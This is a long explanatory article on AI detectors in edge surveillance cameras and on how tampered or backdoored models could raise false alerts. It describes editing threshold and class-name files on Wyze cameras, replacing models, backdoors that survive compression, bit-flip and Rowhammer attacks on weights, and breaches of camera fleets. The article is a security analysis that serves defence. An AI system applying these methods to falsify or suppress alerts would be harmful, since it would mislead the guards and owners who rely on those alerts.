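# AI surveillance on edge devices and false alerts from compromised models

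## How surveillance video is analysed and why the analysis moved into cameras

Video surveillance is the use of cameras to watch a place for crime, accidents or trespass. For most of its history, people did all of the watching, either live on monitors or from recordings after an incident. Video analytics is software that does part of that work. It detects people, vehicles, weapons or smoke and notifies someone when a detection meets a rule. Since the mid-2010s, this software has mostly relied on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on many labelled examples rather than from hand-written rules.

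Neural networks need a lot of computation, so at first they ran on servers. Many now run on edge devices, which are cameras or small computers near them that analyse the video instead of sending it to a central server. This saves network capacity and keeps footage near the camera. It also puts the model, its settings and its inputs on hardware mounted on a pole or a car-park ceiling, where the owner cannot easily monitor it. Someone who tampers with any of the three could make the system report an intruder or a gun that is not there.

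### From sensor to alert

A frame of video goes through much the same steps wherever the software runs. A small Austrian system is a good example because its builders published nearly every setting. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera attached to a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, with a Hailo-8L, a neural-network accelerator chip rated at 13 TOPS (trillion operations per second).

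The frame starts as a grid of brightness readings, each taken through a red, green or blue filter. An image signal processor fills in the missing colours at each point to make a colour picture, corrects the exposure and suppresses noise. The sensor in the Austrian prototype has 4056 by 3040 pixels. The software takes frames from it at 2028 by 1520, cuts out the centre and shrinks that to 640 by 640, the size the model accepts. These steps remove a lot of detail. If the cut is the largest central square, an object 20 pixels wide in the captured frame is about 8 pixels wide when it reaches the model.

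Some systems also discard some frames before analysing them. *Real-Time, Low-Latency Surveillance Using Entropy-Based Adaptive Buffering and MobileNetV2 on Edge Devices* (Chandrashekar and Sajjanar, 2025) describes a system that computes the entropy of each frame, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. The system adds a weighted term for the change in entropy since the previous frame and discards the frame if the total falls below a cut-off, so footage of an empty corridor needs almost no computing.

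The next stage is the detector, a model that marks objects in an image with a box, a class label and a confidence score. The Austrian team used YOLOv5n-seg, a very small member of the widely used YOLO family, trained on 80 everyday classes such as person, backpack and suitcase. It covers the picture with three grids, of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. The finest grid is for small objects and the coarsest for large ones, and any of the 8,400 cells can propose a box. The confidence score runs from 0 to 1 but is not necessarily a probability, so detections with a score of 0.6 may not be right six times out of ten.

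One real person usually produces a cluster of boxes from neighbouring cells, so the software has to thin them out. The standard procedure, non-maximum suppression, takes all boxes of one class, keeps the one with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with whatever is left. The measure of overlap is "intersection over union":

IoU = area shared by both boxes ÷ area covered by at least one of them

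Two boxes, each 100 pixels wide and 200 high, with one shifted 20 pixels to the side, share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67. This is above the Austrian system's limit of 0.45, so the system removes the lower-scoring box. The boxes around two people standing a little apart overlap less than the limit, so the system keeps both.

The confidence threshold is the score a detection must reach before the system acts on it. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues set it at 0.25, which is permissive. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but makes the system miss more real objects.

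Many systems then apply a persistence rule, requiring for instance that the same object appear in eight of the last ten frames, because even rare errors add up. At 15.2 frames a second, the rate the Austrian prototype reaches, one camera processes about 1.3 million frames a day, so a detector that erred in only one frame out of 100,000 would still err about 13 times a day. A persistence rule filters out brief errors well, such as those caused by a momentary reflection. It works much less well against lasting errors, such as those caused by a coat hanging under the same lamp all night, because the detector tends to repeat its mistake when successive frames are nearly identical.

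The Austrian system has no persistence rule. It compares each frame only with the previous one and fires an event when the number of people rises from zero, so by the published logic a single bad frame is enough to trigger a false alert. The same event cannot fire again for five seconds, which limits repeat alerts but does not prevent the first.

In the last step, the system applies a rule to decide whether a detection should trigger an alert, which is a message to a person or another system. The rule typically combines a class, a zone and a time, such as a person inside the fence after ten at night. Whether a person counts as an intruder depends on such a rule and is hard to tell from the image alone, although Chandrashekar and Sajjanar did train "intruder" as a separate class from "person". The alert may go to a guard's phone, a monitoring centre or directly to a door lock. Omnilert, the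 American company behind the gun-detection system in Baltimore County's schools, advertises verification in as little as three seconds and a response two seconds later, which can include locking doors and dispatching police.

### False alerts, accidental and induced

A false alert is an alert for an object or event that was not there, whatever the cause. Most have ordinary causes, such as shadows, animals, rain on the lens or a model too small for its job. An induced false alert is one that someone caused on purpose, which can happen in three ways. An attacker who gets into the device can change its settings, its model file or the values in its memory. An attacker who trains or supplies the model can plant a backdoor before delivery, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. An attacker with access to neither the device nor the model can use a printed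 pattern, a projected light or a false signal to make an untampered model err. The first two methods leave the operator with a compromised model, meaning one whose weights, settings or surrounding software have changed against the operator's intention. In the third, the model is working as its makers built it. The guard who receives the alert may well see the same message in every case.

### Four places to run the detector

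The detector can run in a data centre, on a server at the site, in a small box near the camera or on a chip inside it. Omnilert, which sells software for servers, claims it can process 55 high-definition streams at 15 frames a second on one NVIDIA RTX 4060, an ordinary consumer graphics card. Its customers can put the servers in data centres or on their own premises. Small boxes handle far fewer streams. In *DIALER*, Ryu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a compact vision model on a Jetson Orin NX, a credit-card-sized computer for such work, and found that two streams was the practical limit. With three, the model missed a one-second deadline in 76.4% of the time windows. The Raspberry Pi in Austria serves one camera.

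Those figures give a rough idea of how many computers would hold a copy of the model in a 1,000-camera system. They come from different tasks and models, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Arrangement | What leaves the site | Processors holding the model, for 1,000 cameras | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central or cloud server | All the video | About 19 graphics cards | Needs a fast, reliable connection at every site |
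| On-site server | Alerts and selected clips | About 19 cards, or at least one per site | Someone must buy, house and maintain a server at each site |
| Edge box | Alerts and selected clips | About 500, at two cameras each | Little computing power; many boxes to look after |
| In-camera chip | Alerts and descriptions; video only if recorded elsewhere | 1,000 | Room for only the smallest models |

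The meaning of "edge" varies in video surveillance. Telecom engineers use it for a server in a nearby exchange, and some researchers use it for a rack in the same building as the cameras. Both the server and the rack are much easier to guard than a camera on a lamp post.

The Swedish camera maker Axis says it shipped its first in-camera analytics, a motion detection feature, in 2001 and opened its cameras to analytics applications in 2009 through a platform called ACAP (Axis, 2026). Motion detection needs little more than a comparison of successive frames, but recognising a person takes a neural network, so it had to wait for cheap accelerators. In the Austrian tests, the same detector took about 2,000 milliseconds per frame on the Raspberry Pi's own processor, long enough for somebody to walk through the picture between analysed frames. On the Hailo chip it took an average of 65 milliseconds,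 although the reported range for normal operation is 85 to 150.

### Bandwidth, delay, cost and privacy law

Bandwidth is the easiest reason to quantify. Ryu and colleagues give a data rate of up to 56 megabits per second (Mbps) for one 4K security camera sending compressed video at 30 frames a second. At that rate, a thousand cameras would need 56 gigabits per second and produce about 600 terabytes a day, and a one-gigabit line could carry 17 cameras. However, 56 Mbps is a maximum taken from a general guide to video bitrates, not from measurements on surveillance systems, and video from a fixed camera facing a still scene compresses far better. Even at a tenth of that rate, a thousand cameras would need 5.6 gigabits per second around the clock.

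Kundu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence*, simulated a network of the same size. Sending compressed video to servers near the cameras cut the load on the operator's network by about 68% compared with sending raw streams to one centre. Sending low-resolution video and restoring the detail with software on arrival cut it by 81.2%. Processing the video on the premises, and passing on mainly metadata with an occasional frame, cut it by 98.8%, which would reduce the 56 gigabits above to about 0.7. Kundu, Lin and colleagues work for NVIDIA, which sells processors for all three approaches, and they call their numbers illustrative. There is little doubt, though, that processing on the premises reduces the load, because metadata is much smaller than video.

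Avoiding network delay is a strong reason to analyse video in the camera when the connection is bad, but otherwise a weaker one than camera makers suggest. In the experiments of *Progressive Semantic Communication for Efficient Edge-Cloud Vision-Language Models* (2026), one image took 8.8 seconds to reach a server over a 1 Mbps link, 93.9% of the total wait, though the researchers sent it uncompressed and an ordinary JPEG would have been many times smaller. The delay is much shorter on faster links. *INAR-VL* (2026), a study of when to pass an image from a local model to a cloud model, reports that sending a 250-kilobyte image takes 133 milliseconds at 15 Mbps and 7 at 300 Mbps, while the whole response took over 400 milliseconds even on a gigabit line. A server's faster processor can easily make up for the transfer time. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), which measured models that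 steer robots, a server with a consumer graphics card performed better than the robot's own computer in most conditions, except on extremely poor networks. Robots differ from cameras, but both involve the same choice between a fast distant chip and a slow local one. An edge device does have the advantage of continuing to detect when the connection is down.

Analysing video in the camera saves on network charges and servers, but it adds other costs. A server shares one processor among dozens of cameras, while a chip in every camera sits idle for much of a quiet night, and edge devices need more maintenance and scale less well, as *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of the field. *R2E-VID* (2026), which divides video analysis between edge and cloud as the content changes, reports a saving of 35% to 60% in inference cost (the cost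 of running the model) with no loss of accuracy, which supports a mixture rather than moving everything into the camera. Hardware prices also favour a mixture. Omdia expects memory and storage to keep getting more expensive through 2027 because AI data centres are buying so much of both, and it advises owners to look at hybrid set-ups, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Omdia: Three strategic shifts are shaping the surveillance market*.

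Privacy law is the remaining reason, and in Europe it may matter as much as bandwidth. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a picture that can identify someone is personal data. Article 5(1)(c) requires data minimisation, which means an organisation may collect only what is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. A company that sends footage to an outside cloud service also needs a legal basis for doing so, a contract with the processor and, in some cases, records of the processing. These rules allow cloud analysis but make local analysis easier to defend. Blurring faces before upload is a compromise, but Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues reject it, partly because researchers have identified people in blurred images.

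### A camera system that keeps no pictures

The Austrian prototype minimises data about as far as possible. The software discards each frame's pixels once the detector has processed them, and never writes them to disk or sends them over the network. It keeps labels, scores and box coordinates for one processing cycle, then discards the scores and coordinates. The remaining record of an event contains a time, a type such as "person entered", a class name and a short phrase, usually fewer than 100 tokens (word fragments) in all.

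A second model, the 3.8-billion-parameter language model Phi-3 Mini, runs on the same Raspberry Pi and describes the event in one or two sentences for a security operator, such as "One individual has entered the monitored area." Writing them takes about 43 seconds and occupies all four processor cores. Detection continues in the meantime because the two jobs run separately, with a queue of two events between them. When the queue is full, the software silently drops new events. The language model's instructions also let it answer "No alert." if nothing needs attention, in which case the software suppresses the message and keeps no log of it. The paper acknowledges that the model sometimes embellishes events with plausible details that were not in the data, and recommends a fixed text template for anything urgent.

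They describe the privacy guarantee as structural because no pixels exist by the time anything leaves the device. That holds for the software as they wrote it, but someone who could replace that software could presumably keep the frames. The system is a proof of concept, and they judged its compliance with the GDPR themselves.

### Getting a model onto the chip

Developers shrink detectors after training them on large computers. One method is distillation, in which a large model's outputs guide the training of a small one. Ryu and colleagues used DINOv3-S, a compact model with 21 million parameters that was distilled from a model with 7 billion.

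The other common method is quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it fits a small chip. Training normally uses 32 bits for each weight. Eight bits allow only 256 different values, so the software picks a step size s and stores each weight w as the whole number nearest to w/s. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the stored numbers run from −127 to 127, then s is about 0.0079. A weight of 0.300 becomes 38, which the chip reads back as 0.299. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, and a model of 21 million parameters shrinks from 84 megabytes to 21. The loss of accuracy is usually small. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues cite earlier work in which 8-bit models stayed within 1% to 2% of the accuracy of the originals. Developers can reduce the loss further with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the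 network learns weights that tolerate it.

Chandrashekar and Sajjanar trained their detector this way and ran it on two small boards. On a Jetson Nano, at 16-bit precision, it took 38.7 milliseconds per frame and drew 9.5 watts. On a Raspberry Pi 4, it took 47.3 milliseconds and drew 7.2 watts. They report accuracies of 92.5% and 90.1%. The work is a small preprint that uses a home-made, partly synthetic data set, so the speeds are more informative than the accuracies.

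A compiler then translates the shrunken network into instructions for one particular chip, producing a binary file that other chips generally cannot use. The Austrian team found that the ready-made files for the newer YOLOv8 were for the larger Hailo-8 and would not run on their Hailo-8L without recompilation, so they settled for an older model that the manufacturer supplied already compiled. Using precompiled models is ordinary practice, so an operator often receives the detector as a finished file from somebody else, after several conversions. Each conversion can introduce or conceal a fault. A backdoor can survive compression, and some backdoors become active only once the model has been compressed.

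After a model is installed in a camera, the scene can change as the seasons turn, the council replaces the street lamps, or someone knocks the camera out of position. Engineers call the resulting mismatch with the training data "data drift", and it reduces the accuracy of small models in particular. Retraining on the camera is seldom practical. Ryu and colleagues put the computing it requires, including labelling new examples, at 3.3 to 9 times what detection alone needs. They propose a stronger small model that is never retrained. Theirs averaged 88.8% accuracy on four streams of driving video, but it labelled 41% of the trucks as cars. A model that is good at recognising common objects can have a high average accuracy despite frequent errors on rarer ones, and weapons are far rarer than trucks in most surveillance footage.

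The vendor usually retrains the model centrally, compresses and compiles the new version, signs the package and puts it on a server. The cameras download it, check the signature if their makers built in such a check, write the file to storage and restart. Omnilert says its gun detector is in its 38th revision after five years, or about one revision every seven weeks. Customers want these updates. In a survey by Genetec, a Canadian maker of security software, updates and new features were the most common reason for connecting a security system to the cloud, at 60%, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Genetec Exec Highlights IT-Security Divide at Montreal Briefing* (2026).

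### How far the move has gone

Nobody seems to publish a reliable count of cameras that run their own detectors. The closest figure is from MarketPublishers (2026), a seller of market reports, which estimates that about 65.4 million AI surveillance cameras were produced in 2025, at an average price of $148. The public summary doesn't explain the method. The estimate implies a total value of $9.7 billion, a bit over a third of the $27 billion that Omdia gives for the entire video surveillance market that year, so it is not absurd. ABI Research's *Global Installed Base of Smart City Cameras with an AI Chipset* (2021) forecast that more than 65% of cameras shipped in 2025 would have an AI chip, a figure that still circulates.

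Chip makers publish firmer numbers, though for chips rather than cameras. Ambarella, whose processors go into cameras, cars and drones, reported an installed base of more than 50 million AI chips in September 2026. A year earlier, its chief executive said it had shipped more than 36 million edge AI processors to date, according to a statement carried by TipRanks. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, and neither separates cameras from other devices, but the increase is large enough that it probably reflects real growth.

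Having a camera with an AI chip does not mean that its owner uses the chip. ITdaily's *Hybrid cloud and AI are key focuses for physical security* reports that about one in five end users in Genetec's survey of 7,368 security professionals applied AI or language models to security. Wilson (2026), in *State of the Market*, cites a separate survey by the monitoring company Pro-Vigil, which found that 15% of businesses were using AI in their physical security at the end of 2024. An analyst at Novaira Insights told the trade magazine asmag that AI had so far been used mainly to make video analytics more accurate, and that few customers had adopted automation across a whole system.

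Many systems remain hybrid or server-based. Most of Genetec's respondents prefer a mixture of local and cloud equipment; only 19% favour keeping everything on the premises and 18% putting everything in the cloud. These preferences concern security systems as a whole and do not show where the detector runs. Storage tends to stay local, while management, updates and some of the analytics go to the cloud. Axis has a commercial interest in promoting smart cameras, but its 2025 report *The state of AI in video surveillance*, based on eleven interviews with its business partners, also describes a shift from on-site servers to a combination of in-camera and cloud analysis. Part of the reason is that small models cannot do everything. ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* reports that advanced behaviour detection, for example, is not yet available on most devices.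 A vice president at the camera company Verkada told Wilson that the best results come from combining small specialised models on the camera with larger ones in the cloud.

### What the move changes for security

Local analysis is safer in some respects. Video that is never transmitted cannot be intercepted in transit, and an attacker who breaks into one camera gets only that camera's view, whereas a central archive would expose footage from every camera. On the blog of Motorola Solutions, which sells video security systems, Kaine (2026) cites a 30% rise in attacks on such systems in 2025, with attackers exposing footage and disabling devices. The figure does not distinguish attacks on servers from attacks on cameras. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also count reduced exposure to network attacks among the benefits of running models locally, since only the device itself needs defending.

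Attackers can often physically reach the cameras, however, since many are in public places, or buy one to study. Cameras that run copies of the same AI model are also likely to share its weaknesses. Manufacturers can put the model in a protected area of the chip, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite numerous demonstrations of ways to bypass that kind of isolation. In their review of 71 papers, about a third of the work on attacks concerned adversarial inputs, which make a model give wrong answers, but none of the defence papers addressed them. Half of the defences dealt with theft of the model. Preventing theft protects the vendor's property but does very little to help a guard decide whether an alert is genuine.

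Many installations still have a central server, but it now controls the cameras instead of storing their video. Cameras that receive updates usually get them from one channel for the whole fleet, and whoever controlled that channel could in principle change every detector at once. Management software carries the same risk. Omnilert, for example, advertises control of tens of thousands of cameras from a single console. A breach of these systems could alter what the cameras report, whereas a breach of the older servers exposed footage. The owner would then need proof of which model each camera had actually loaded, which a technique called attestation is meant to provide. The people in charge of the cameras are not always the most worried about such breaches. In Genetec's survey, 27% of those who work in physical security named cybersecurity as a priority, compared with 47% of IT staff.

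Systems that analyse video locally can still keep the frames, and many do. Omnilert sends a still image and a short clip with each alert, and a camera with its own detector can record to a disk on the premises. But the privacy case for edge devices is strongest, and the storage saving greatest, when they delete the footage. If an operator of the Austrian system doubted a message reporting one individual in the monitored area, they would have only a time and the word "person" to check. The system does not keep the detector's score, the position of the bounding box or the frame, so nothing on the device would show that the person was never there.

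## Changing the settings, model file or memory of a camera

An intruder who controls a camera that runs its own detector can make it raise a false alert in several ways. The simplest is to forge the alert message without touching the detector. Editing the settings, which hold the confidence threshold and class names, takes a little more work. Replacing the model file is harder, because the new model must run on the same chip and give its results in the form that the other software expects. Changing individual weights in memory while the model runs is the hardest. Forging a message or editing a settings file takes ordinary computing skill and no knowledge of machine learning.

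### The Wyze cameras

The best-documented case involves cheap home cameras from the American company Wyze. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) describe taking control of three camera models and studying the person detector inside. They work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems. They started with the older V3, using tools that hobbyists had already published, then moved on to the V3 Pro, which has an accelerator chip for neural networks, and the V4, released in March 2024.

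They got into the V3 Pro and the V4 through a flaw in the setup procedure that let them run any command with full control of the camera. Wyze fixed the flaw in the V3 Pro in January 2024, before the team could report it, but the same flaw then turned up in the V4. HiddenLayer's *Wyze Cam v4 Vulnerability Report* (2024) lists firmware up to and including version 4.52.4.9887 as affected, and Tracey and colleagues give 4.52.7.0367 as the version with the fix. In MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, the version list for *CVE-2024-37066* (2024) agrees with HiddenLayer's, but the description gives an earlier cut-off, 4.50.4.9222, so an owner who read only the description could wrongly conclude that a camera was safe.

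The camera downloaded the detector from Wyze's servers, separately from the firmware that Wyze publishes. The download was a set of ten files, including the program that runs the detector, a software library with the model embedded in it, and two plain-text settings files. An owner therefore cannot tell from the firmware version which model the camera is running. The V3 Pro's built-in storage also held six other model files, for faces, number plates, people and vehicles. The team found no program that used them, and the camera worked normally after they were deleted, so an inspector who checked only those files would have missed the model in use.

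The working detector had five classes: person, vehicle, pet, package and face. The camera alerted its owner to a person only if the confidence score was above 0.5, and a face alone did not count as a person. The two settings files listed the class names and an upper and lower threshold for each class. The team edited the thresholds to suppress detections, which stopped the camera from reporting people. They also made a person appear as a package by editing the class names.

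The edited settings took effect, so the camera evidently did not check them after the download. It also ran a copy of the detector program that the team had modified to print confidence scores. Wyze's fixes blocked the team's way into the camera, but HiddenLayer reports no change to the settings files, so someone who found another way in might still be able to edit them.

The flaw worked only during setup, so an attacker would probably have had to handle the camera or stand near it at the right moment. According to SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024), a report on the team's talk at the DEF CON hacking conference, the researchers themselves considered the work too impractical to threaten owners. However, the difficult part was getting into the camera, and an attacker who already controlled one would only need to make the edit, which was trivial.

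### From hiding people to inventing them

The HiddenLayer team wanted to evade the camera and did not try to make it report a person who was not there. The same controls could probably produce false alerts, although this is an inference.

In the V3 Pro, one program runs the detector and another runs the camera, and they exchange short structured messages. The alert message, which reports the detector's result, contains an identifier, a class name and the coordinates of the box, but no confidence score, so the receiving program cannot check the score. An intruder's program with full control of the camera could presumably send a message of the same form. The team recorded these messages and ran their own pictures through the detector, but they used a separate channel to keep the camera's main program from interfering, and no forged result reached an owner's phone.

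The Austrian prototype would be easier to deceive in this way because it keeps no pictures to check a forged record against. A confidence threshold or a persistence rule would not stop the forgery, because both act before the software writes the message. A system that attaches a picture to every alert, as Omnilert's does, is harder to fool because the forger would also need a convincing picture, though an old frame from the same camera might be enough.

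Editing the class names is almost as direct. If an edit can turn "person" into "package", another should be able to turn "vehicle" into "person", and the camera would then report an intruder each time a car drove past. In a sense, the published test already produced a false report, since the camera reported a package where there was none. Tracey and colleagues do not say whether the owner received an alert about it.

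Lowering the threshold lets through mistakes that the detector was already making. Detectors typically produce far more weak candidates than strong ones, so the number of alerts can rise steeply as the threshold falls. In an invented example, shadows, bags and cats in a car park give a camera 500 candidate "person" boxes a night. Of these, 380 score between 0.1 and 0.2, 90 between 0.2 and 0.3, 22 between 0.3 and 0.4, 6 between 0.4 and 0.5, and 2 above 0.5. Five real people also walk through, four of whom score above 0.5 and one 0.35.

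| Threshold | False alerts a night | Real people reported | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 120 | 5 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 5 | 99% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 multiplies the false alerts by 60 and detects one more real person. Across 1,000 such cameras, false alerts would rise from 2,000 a night to 120,000. The example assumes that every candidate above the threshold causes one alert. A persistence rule or a minimum gap between alerts would reduce these numbers, but a gap of five seconds, as in the Austrian system, still allows 17,280 alerts a day. An intruder who can edit the threshold can probably edit the gap too.

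The methods also differ in how much control they give the intruder. A lower threshold produces alerts whenever the detector errs, so the intruder cannot choose when they occur. With swapped class names, the intruder can cause an alert by driving a car past the camera. The intruder can send a forged message at any time and have it report anything. However, a small change to a threshold is probably the hardest of these to notice. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 quadruples the false alerts, but an operator could easily blame six extra alerts a night on the weather.

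### Replacing the model

An intruder who replaced the model, for instance with one containing a backdoor, could control much more precisely when the camera errs, but this takes more skill. HiddenLayer's researchers found public tools that convert models from common formats into the proprietary format of the camera's chip maker, Ingenic, so the format is not much of a barrier. But when they wrote a small program to run detections on the camera, the boxes came out in the wrong places, and they could not test the program on an ordinary computer because no emulator existed for the accelerator chip. They did not replace the model, but the camera ran their modified detector program, so it would quite possibly have accepted a modified model too.

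The clearest evidence of altered models comes from phone apps. In the literature that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, an attack called DeepPayload (2021) tampered with models inside finished apps, succeeding on 54 of 116 apps and recognising its trigger 93.5% of the time. A 2023 attack tampered with the preprocessing, the steps that prepare a picture for the model, and had a success rate of 81.56% in a study of 320 apps. This kind of attack leaves the model file unchanged, so checking the model alone would not detect it. Phone apps are easier targets than cameras because anyone can download an app, alter it and offer the altered copy to others. To alter a camera's model, an attacker has to reach the camera or the server that supplies the model.

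### Flipping bits in memory

A running model keeps its weights in memory as patterns of bits, and one wrong bit can make a great difference. The standard 32-bit format uses one bit s for the sign, eight bits for an exponent e and 23 bits for a fraction m:

weight = (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × (1 + m/2^23)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 126, which is 01111110 in binary. If the leading 0 becomes a 1, the exponent rises to 254 and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight changes by about one part in eight million.

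Quantization limits the damage a flipped bit can do. In the earlier example of 8-bit storage, a weight of 0.300 became the whole number 38, or 00100110. If its leading bit flips, the stored number becomes −90, which the chip converts back to about −0.71. The error is serious, but an 8-bit weight cannot leave its range of roughly −1 to 1. Camera chips commonly run 8-bit models, so results for 32-bit models probably overstate the effect of a single flip on a camera's model.

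Single flips can make a detector report objects that do not exist. In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), Qutub, Geissler and colleagues at Intel and the Technical University of Munich simulated random flips in 32-bit detectors. They were studying natural faults, such as those that cosmic radiation causes, rather than attacks. Most flips made no difference. Flips in the weights changed the number of false or missed objects in between 1.5% and 4.2% of images. But in the affected images, YOLOv3, an older relative of the Austrian detector, reported on average between 59 and 198 additional false objects, depending on the data set. The average confidence of its detections also rose from between 0.52 and 0.65 to nearly 1, so a higher threshold would not have removed the false ones. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, produced essentially no additional false objects but lost between 10% and 30% of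 its correct detections in the affected images.

Requiring a detection to persist across several frames does not necessarily prevent false alerts either. Qutub and colleagues also simulated bits that stay stuck at 1 while YOLOv3 processes 126 successive frames of driving video. They counted a false object as persistent if it stayed in or near the same part of the picture in at least 10 of 15 frames. About 3% of the faults in weights produced a persistent false object. Among faults in a weight's leading exponent bit, 96% did, and the false boxes covered more than 81% of the picture on average. A guard watching the video would probably recognise this as a malfunction, but software that checks only for a "person" inside a zone might well send the alert.

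An attacker would choose which bits to flip, and chosen flips can do far more damage than random ones. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) found that as many as 100,000 random flips of sign bits did not consistently reduce accuracy in many image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Two chosen flips reduced the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 by 99.8%. Flips do the most damage in the early layers, which pick out simple features such as edges, because every later layer depends on them. One or two chosen flips also ruined the detectors Mask R-CNN and YOLOv8-seg. In one example, a single flip made YOLOv8-seg miss a dog and report a bird. None of these studies comes closer to a deliberate false detection, but Galil and colleagues were trying to break the model and did not choose the bird.

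Other researchers have made models give a wrong answer chosen in advance, though only with classifiers. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) reports an attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18 that forced a chosen image into a chosen class every time. It needed an average of 7.37 bit flips and reduced accuracy on other images by 0.09%, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal it. *Aegis* (2023), a paper on defences, describes two further methods, TBT and ProFlip, which use bit flips to plant a backdoor in a model already in use. The 8-bit result shows that quantization does not prevent a targeted attack. But a classifier must give every picture a label, while a detector can report nothing, so the result does not show that seven flips would make a detector report a person in an empty yard.

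These attacks work only if the attacker can change the chosen bits. Galil and colleagues, for example, assume write access to the stored weights, but someone with that much access to a camera could usually edit its settings instead. Bit flips matter most when an attacker can run a program on the device but lacks permission to change its files. The best-known technique for this is Rowhammer, in which a program reads rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there.

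*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 for workstations. The attack produced eight flips. A single flip cut the accuracy of five image classifiers with 16-bit weights by 56% to 80%. The memory's error correction was off, and the attacker had to be running programs on the same card as the victim, which is more like a shared server than a camera. The low-power memory in small boards and phones is also vulnerable. Lin and colleagues cite earlier tests in which about 4,800 rapid accesses to a row were enough to cause flips in one generation of it, LPDDR4, compared with 139,000 in the older DDR3 memory of ordinary computers.

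None of these studies caused real memory faults in a surveillance camera, and none made a detector report a chosen object in an empty scene. This kind of attack is most likely on cameras that accept applications from outside developers, because such an application runs on the device without full control of it. Checking the model file when the camera starts would not detect a bit that flipped afterwards.

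### Camera fleets under attack in 2025 and 2026

Attackers already break into cameras in large numbers. In *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026), the security company Hunt.io describes how a single operator compromised more than 14,530 devices from the Chinese manufacturer Dahua between 17 June and 22 July 2026. Hunt.io's researchers learned this by copying the contents of a server the operator had left open. The operator got into most of the devices by guessing passwords. The operator's tools collected passwords and still pictures, and discarded any picture that was both dark and featureless. On 1,923 cameras, they also created an extra account that survives a password change and, on most firmware versions, a factory reset.

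Hunt.io's researchers found that the confirmed locations of the hacked cameras were concentrated in Ukraine and Russia, but that the largest single haul came from Mexican and Vietnamese networks, which the headline of SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia* omits. The attacker also saved the stolen passwords in a format that Dahua's own management software can load, 255 devices at a time, which suggests a plan to manage the cameras together. Someone with an administrator's account can normally change a camera's detection settings, so the attacker could probably have tampered with the alerts of many of these devices, although Hunt.io describes only stolen pictures and passwords and a means of keeping access.

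A smaller campaign followed in the autumn against cameras and recorders from Hikvision, another Chinese manufacturer. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал dates the main wave to between 23 September and 1 October 2026 in *Хтось масово зламує вебкамери в Україні* (2026). The attackers tried a 2021 flaw that lets anyone run commands on an unpatched device, but they sent only a harmless test command. The security company GreyNoise, which detected the attempts, could not confirm that any camera had been compromised, according to Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign*. Cybernews also recounts reports that Israel hacked Iranian traffic cameras for years to follow the country's leaders, and that Iran used private cameras in Israel to gather intelligence.

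None of the cases found for 2025 and 2026 includes a reported change to a detector, threshold or alert. The attackers' aims probably explain much of this, because a spy wants the camera to keep working normally and a burst of false alerts might lead the owner to inspect it. But investigators usually work from network traffic and the attackers' servers, so they could easily miss a slightly lower threshold inside one camera. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence that such tampering is not widespread than that it has never happened.

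Security failures have also affected the systems that connect cameras. Digitec's *Recordings from baby cameras freely accessible* (2026) describes a fault in the platform of Meari, a Chinese company whose cameras many brands sell under their own names. At least 1.1 million devices in 118 countries sent information through a shared message channel, and anyone could extract a single key from the Android app that gave access to all of them. Sammy Azdoufal, who discovered the fault, showed that outsiders could see the pictures. It is unclear from the article whether they could also have sent messages in a camera's name, which forging an alert would require. Meari has since fixed most of the faults Azdoufal described.

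TechRadar's *Hackers are breaking into company networks via hacked CCTV camera software* (2026) reports a handful of incidents in September and October in which attackers got into company computers through camera management software. TechRadar's *Hackers are using security cameras to break into corporate networks* (2026) describes a separate campaign in which attackers exploited GeoVision surveillance systems at 13 organisations and used the computers to mine cryptocurrency. In both cases, the attackers wanted the network or its computing power and had no apparent interest in what the cameras detected.

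In the best-known breach of a central console, hackers obtained a "super administrator" account at the American camera company Verkada in 2021, which gave them access to 150,000 cameras in hospitals, prisons, schools and factories, according to Živě.cz's *Hackeři získali přístup ke 150 000 kamerám*. They said they had seen live pictures and customers' archives. Many employees, including interns, could reportedly use the same account.

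An attack through an update server could be hard for owners to notice. Wyze's cameras, for example, could have received an altered threshold or model without any change in the firmware version that owners see. If the cameras accept only files digitally signed by the manufacturer, an intruder on the server also needs the signing key. None of the fleet cases found involved a malicious update to a detector.

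## Models trained to raise an alert on a hidden signal

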